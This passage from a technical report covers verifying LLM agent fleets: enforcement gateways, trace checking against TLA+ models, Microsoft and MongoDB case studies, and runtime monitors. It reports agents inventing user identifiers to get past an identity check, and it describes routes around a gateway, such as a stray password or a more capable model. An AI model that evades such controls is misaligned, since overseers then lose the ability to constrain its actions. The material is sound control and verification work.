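The research on language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly stays inside software, where the proposal faces the fewest objections. TraceFix, the system by Xia and colleagues that checks agents' coordination protocols, has the proposal's three parts on a small scale. Its world model consists of locks, messages and each agent's steps, its specification includes freedom from deadlock, and its verifier is a model checker. Some runs still got stuck because the agents didn't always follow the verified order of steps. The world model was too narrow by Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, since it left out something the agents could do. The lock server can fix this by enforcing the order. An agent that orders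 chemicals or advises a patient has no comparable server to control its actions before they take effect.

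## Checking that the deployment matches the model

An engineer who has proved a property for every fleet size still has to show that the proof applies to the running fleet. To do this, the engineer lists the proof's assumptions, enforces as many as possible, and monitors the rest while the fleet runs. The engineer also compares the code with the model and, after every change, checks whether the proof still applies.

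### Assumptions as observations

Nobody can check an assumption as vague as "the lock works". The proof of the merge lock relies on more specific assumptions, and a log entry could refute each of them:

| Assumption | What to record | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and taking the lock are one step | A new turn number each time a copy takes the lock | Two copies with the same number |
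| Only the merging copy can release the lock | The turn number in each release | The lock becomes free without a release that has the current number |
| A copy can change the main branch only while it holds the lock | Every change to the branch, with its turn number | A change without the current number |
| A restart doesn't free the lock | The lock's state before and after each restart | Taken before, free after |

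The record of changes to the main branch has to come from the repository, because a copy that bypasses the lock leaves no entry in the lock server's log and may report its own changes incorrectly.

The assumption that the copies have no other way to communicate is much harder to check. An engineer can list the services that two copies share and log every write to them, but may overlook a channel, which the log then won't cover. A proof that doesn't need isolation, such as the one for the merge lock, is safer.

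Khan gives an example of a written list of assumptions. The proofs about programs that control agents' access to shared data rely on two axioms, one of which is that different names always refer to different things. They also assume that the lock in Rust's standard library behaves like the lock in the model. Khan lists what remains unproved, including liveness and the effects of processors that reorder reads and writes.

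### A gateway that permits only the template's actions

A gateway is a program that every action with outside effects must pass through. It holds the credentials, tracks each copy's local state, and refuses any action that the template doesn't allow in that state. In the merge-lock example, only the gateway can write to the main branch, so it can refuse a merge from a copy that is still "working". The proof then depends on the gateway rather than on whether the language model follows instructions.

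The gateway has to enforce the order of steps as well as the list of permitted operations. TraceFix relied on prompts rather than its monitor to keep the steps in order, and some runs got stuck. Xia and colleagues suggest enforcing the order by having the monitor track each agent's position in its program.

As *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out, a monitor that checks one action can't assess actions the agent hasn't generated yet. A verified template solves this problem for the property it covers, because every permitted step preserves the invariant. A handwritten list of forbidden actions doesn't guarantee that the invariant will hold.

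Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as "send no email outside the company after reading customer data". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses recorded runs from agent-security benchmarks to examine how well monitors can enforce such rules. It concludes that monitors need reliable records of where data came from. If an agent reads customer data through a route that the gateway doesn't log, the gateway will let through a later email to an outsider.

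A gateway can't prevent harm done by permitted actions. A copy can wait its turn, take the lock and merge code that deletes customers' files, and every step will match the template. The gateway also can't stop an action that never reaches it, such as one made with a password somebody left in a configuration file. A useful test for such gaps is to switch the gateway off and try every outside action from inside a copy's environment. Any action that still succeeds can bypass the gateway.

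### What happens to blocked agents

Blocking actions that break the rules can keep a fleet safe but also stop it from finishing its work. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline and retail customers, using two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Enforcement blocked up to 94 percent of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly.

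The agents often invented user identifiers to get past a required identity check. When blocked, they seldom found a permitted way to continue. GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 21 percent of cases on simpler tasks, and recovery was close to zero on complex retail tasks.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives this finding its lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single, unreplicated study on one benchmark. Both models are also small, and stronger ones may recover better. The survey cites a similar pattern on another benchmark, where the best agent completed fewer than 40 percent of tasks while obeying every safety rule. On a third benchmark, an agent designed for safety did considerably better than ordinary agents.

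Blocking can also help agents succeed. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), simple checks on tool inputs and database state raised task success by stopping actions that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete. The effect of blocking on task success therefore depends on what the agent can still do afterwards.

An engineer can plan for this by adding refusals to the template. For instance, a copy might return to "working" when the gateway refuses its merge, and the engineer can then check whether refused copies can still finish. Handling invented identifiers requires a gateway that compares each identifier with the real records. The survey found no system that does this.

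A 94 percent blocking rate is far too low to support a proof, because a single forbidden action can break the invariant. If each of 30,000 copies attempted one forbidden action a day, 1,800 of those actions would get through daily.

### Comparing the code with the model

The gateway and the lock server are programs that may differ from the model. A program refines a model if the model allows everything the program can do. Any safety property of the model then holds for the program. A proof of refinement covers every possible run of the program. Khan proved refinement for three programs that manage shared data.

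For most existing software, a refinement proof would take too much work. Engineers can instead use conformance checking, which compares the program with the model on a limited number of runs. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes two methods. Trace checking records what the program did and checks whether the model allows it. Test generation takes behaviour from the model and tests whether the program can reproduce it. Trace checking matters more for a safety guarantee, because the danger is program behaviour that the model leaves out.

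Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, carry out trace checking with the model checker TLC:

1. Engineers add code that writes a log entry whenever the program changes shared state, for example by sending a message or taking a lock.
2. A script merges the logs of all processes into one sequence.
3. TLC searches the model for a path that matches the sequence.
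4. If no path matches, the longest partial match shows where the program and the model diverge.

TLC can check an incomplete log by trying every possible value for whatever is missing, but this can take a lot of computation. For a protocol with 16 participants and a log of 90 entries, TLC examined 91 states when the log was complete. When the log contained only the names of events, one search method examined about 557,000 states and another didn't finish within an hour. So with a complete log, the work depends mainly on the log's length, not on the enormous number of states that a large fleet could be in.

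A faulty run can also pass if its log is incomplete, because TLC may fill the gaps with values that never occurred. Even with complete logs, the method checks only the recorded runs.

Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they tried, with three kinds of cause:

- **An error in the program.** A coordinator counted "prepared" messages without recording who had sent them. If one participant sent the message twice, the coordinator could commit too early.
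- **A model that is too strict.** A program allowed a node to send itself a message, which the model ruled out.
- **Steps of different sizes.** A program did in one step what the model did in two, or the reverse.

### Experience at Microsoft and MongoDB

Engineers at two companies have reported how much work conformance checking takes on production software:

| System | Method | Effort | Result |
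|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework | Model checking and trace checking | About two engineer-months for the main trace checks | Six bugs |
| MongoDB Server | Trace checking | Two engineers, ten weeks | The team gave up |
| MongoDB Realm Sync | Test generation | One engineer, four weeks | 4,913 tests and one bug |
| MongoDB's storage engine | Test generation | Not reported | 87,143 tests |

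Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework keeps a shared record consistent across several servers. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) reports six bugs, five that threatened safety and one that threatened liveness. Trace checking didn't find all of them. Model checking found one after 48 hours on a 128-core machine. This bug allowed two leaders to win the same election while the group of servers was changing. It had never happened in practice because operators added and removed servers one at a time, but a different routine could have triggered it without any change to the code.

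In another case, trace checking showed that a number used to track copied data could fall in the program but not in the model. The engineers changed one line of the model to allow this and searched again. The search found a sequence of 34 states that violated a main safety property, and a test confirmed that the real program had the same bug. The engineers would have missed this bug if they had stopped once the model matched the logs.

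The attempt on the MongoDB Server failed largely because the model was too simple. Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, explain that it assumed there was never more than one leader, whereas the real system can briefly have two. Recording a consistent state was also hard, because many parts of the server run at once, and finding the right places in the code took about a month. One randomised run departed from the model after four steps, which left more than 2,600 steps unchecked. Only one of the five handwritten tests produced logs that passed. (Davis's later account says that the logs never matched.)

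A more realistic model would have been slower to check. The changes the team did make raised the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the checking time from two seconds to 14 minutes. Davis still considers trace checking worthwhile, but would now model events that are easy to observe, such as network messages, and fix every discrepancy immediately.

Davis and colleagues describe four ways to deal with a mismatch. A team can fix the program, change the model, keep the tests away from the problem, or edit the log so that the program appears to have conformed. Only the first two bring the program and the model closer together. The last two let the check continue, but the running system can still do what the model forbids.

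Test generation worked much better on Realm Sync, which merges changes from different devices. The merging code was only about 1,000 lines long and had a definite correct output for each input. The generated tests exercised all 86 branches of the code, compared with 18 for the handwritten tests and 79 for random testing. The model checker exposed a bug before any of the generated tests ran, when it crashed on a merge rule that never finished. The engineer had copied the merge rules from the code into the model, so the code had the same bug.

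These tests covered three devices that each made one change. The newer storage engine tests in MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) cover two keys and two transactions, and take about 40 minutes to generate and run. Neither set of tests establishes anything for an arbitrary number of participants. An engineer who combines such tests with a proof for every n has to argue separately that larger cases add no new behaviour in the code.

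A gateway or lock server for AI agents can be small enough for either method. Only trace checking is suitable for the agents, because nobody can force a language model to follow a chosen path.

### A log with two overlapping merges

Take the earlier lock server that frees the lock after 60 seconds, in a fleet where a merge takes two seconds per copy. The operator has just increased the fleet from 20 copies to 31, so a merge now takes 62 seconds. The engineer combines the logs of the lock server and the repository and replays them in the model:

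| Time | Event | Does the model allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Copy 7 takes the lock and starts merging | Yes |
| 14:00:20 | Copy 12 asks for the lock | Yes |
| 14:01:00 | The server frees the lock | No, because copy 7 has not released it |
| 14:01:01 | Copy 12 takes the lock and starts merging | The replay has stopped |
| 14:01:02 | Copy 7 finishes merging | The replay has stopped |

The merges overlap for one second. The replay stops just before the overlap, at the event that made it possible. A log that recorded only which copy took the lock would have passed, because TLC could have filled in an unrecorded step in which copy 7 released the lock in time.

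The engineer first has to rule out a faulty log. If two machines' clocks differ by two seconds, merges that happened one after the other can appear to overlap. The engineer can use turn numbers to check for a real overlap without relying on the clocks. If the repository received a write from copy 12's turn before the last write from copy 7's turn, the two turns did overlap.

The proof itself is still correct, but the model lacks an action that the server can perform. The engineer adds it:

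| Action | Copy before | Lock before | Copy after | Lock after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expire | merging | taken | merging | free |

This makes the statement "if the lock is free, nobody is merging" false. The model checker now finds a collision between two copies in five steps: both ask for the lock, one takes it, the lock expires, and the other takes it.

To repair the system, the engineer has each copy prepare its merge separately and send the result to the gateway. The gateway checks the turn number and publishes the result in a single step. When a turn expires, the gateway moves to the next number, so it refuses copy 7's late result and ignores its late release. One program has to both manage the turns and publish the results, because otherwise a turn could expire between the check and the publication, leaving the same kind of gap that made the faulty lock unsafe.

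In the repaired model, "merging" means that a copy is able to change the main branch. A new local state, "expired", stands for a copy that has lost its turn:

| Action | Copy before | Lock before | Copy after | Lock after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expire | merging | taken | expired | free |
| give up | expired | either | working | unchanged |

The engineer only has to check the invariant for these two actions. When a turn expires, the only merging copy stops merging in the same step that frees the lock, so both statements stay true. Giving up changes neither the lock nor which copies are merging. The property therefore holds for every n again.

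However, with 31 or more copies, every merge now takes too long and the gateway rejects it. The fleet is safe but never merges anything. Letting a copy extend its turn while it is still working solves this, as long as a crashed copy still loses its turn. The engineer should keep the log as a test for future versions and replay older logs to see whether the lock had expired before.

### Watching the assumptions while the fleet runs

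Microsoft's engineers check logs from tests and turn off detailed logging in the version customers use. Cirstea and colleagues mention checking a program while it runs, and blocking unsafe steps, as future work. These results are therefore evidence for checks before release but not for continuous monitoring.

Continuously monitoring the merge lock would take little computation. The monitor only has to store which copy's turn it is and check each new entry against that, which takes the same work for ten copies as for 30,000. It may still detect a violation only after the damage is done, so the gateway should enforce whatever it can.

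The operator also needs to decide in advance what happens when an assumption fails:

| What the monitor detects | Planned response |
|---|---|
| A change to the main branch without a valid turn number | The gateway stops all merges until engineers have found and closed the route |
| Messages between copies through an unlisted service | The operator blocks the service and suspends work that relies on isolation |
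| An action that the template doesn't contain | The gateway refuses it, and engineers check whether copies have another way to perform it |
| Missing log entries | The gateway stops all merges, because nobody can tell whether the assumptions still hold |

A stop at the gateway doesn't depend on the agents obeying a command. The model should also include this stop, because a stop that interrupts a merge and frees the lock could cause the collision it is meant to prevent.

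Preventing harm from permitted actions requires a different kind of monitor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes ProbGuard, which uses earlier runs to estimate how likely the current situation is to end in a violation. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65 percent, and the agents still completed about 80 percent of their tasks. Such a monitor can lower a fleet's failure rate, but it can't support a claim that a violation never happens.

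### Changes that void the proof

Whether a change voids a guarantee depends on what the guarantee assumed about the agents:

| Change | Proof that leaves the language model's choices open | Proof or estimate based on the language model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or prompt | Still valid | Void |
| New tool or credential | Void until the template includes the new actions | Void |
| Memory that survives a restart | Void if copies can start in a state the proof didn't cover | Void |
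| New channel between copies | Void if the proof assumed that the channel didn't exist | Void |
| New gateway or lock-server code | Void until engineers have compared it with the model again | Void if the new code changes what agents see or can do |
| More copies | Still valid if the proof covers every n | A proof for every n is still valid, but a fleet-wide estimate needs recalculating |

The proof still holds after the weights change only if the template already includes everything the copies can do. A more capable model may find a way around the gateway that its predecessor never tried, so an upgrade is a good time to repeat the test with the gateway switched off.

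These checks have to be automatic to keep up with development. Engineers merge an average of 16 sets of changes a week into Microsoft's framework, so Howard and colleagues made trace checking part of the automatic tests. An operator of AI agents could also store the exact versions of the template, tools, permissions and gateway with the proof. The gateway could then block any copy whose set-up doesn't match those versions.

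### Judging a claim about any number of copies

| Question to ask | Sufficient answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly holds? | One precise property, with any minimum fleet size | "The fleet is safe" |
| Why does it hold for every n? | An inductive invariant, a completed backward search, or a cutoff theorem whose conditions the template meets | A list of fleet sizes that passed tests |
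| What can a copy do in the model? | Everything its tools and credentials allow | Only what its instructions tell it to do |
| What keeps copies within the model? | A gateway on every route to the outside | The prompt |
| How do you know that the code matches? | A refinement proof, or detailed logs replayed in the model, with every mismatch explained | Engineers edited the logs or avoided certain tests |
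| What happens if an assumption fails? | A monitor detects it and triggers a planned response | Somebody will look into it |
| What has changed since the proof? | Nothing it depends on, or engineers have repeated the affected checks | Nobody knows which versions the proof covered |
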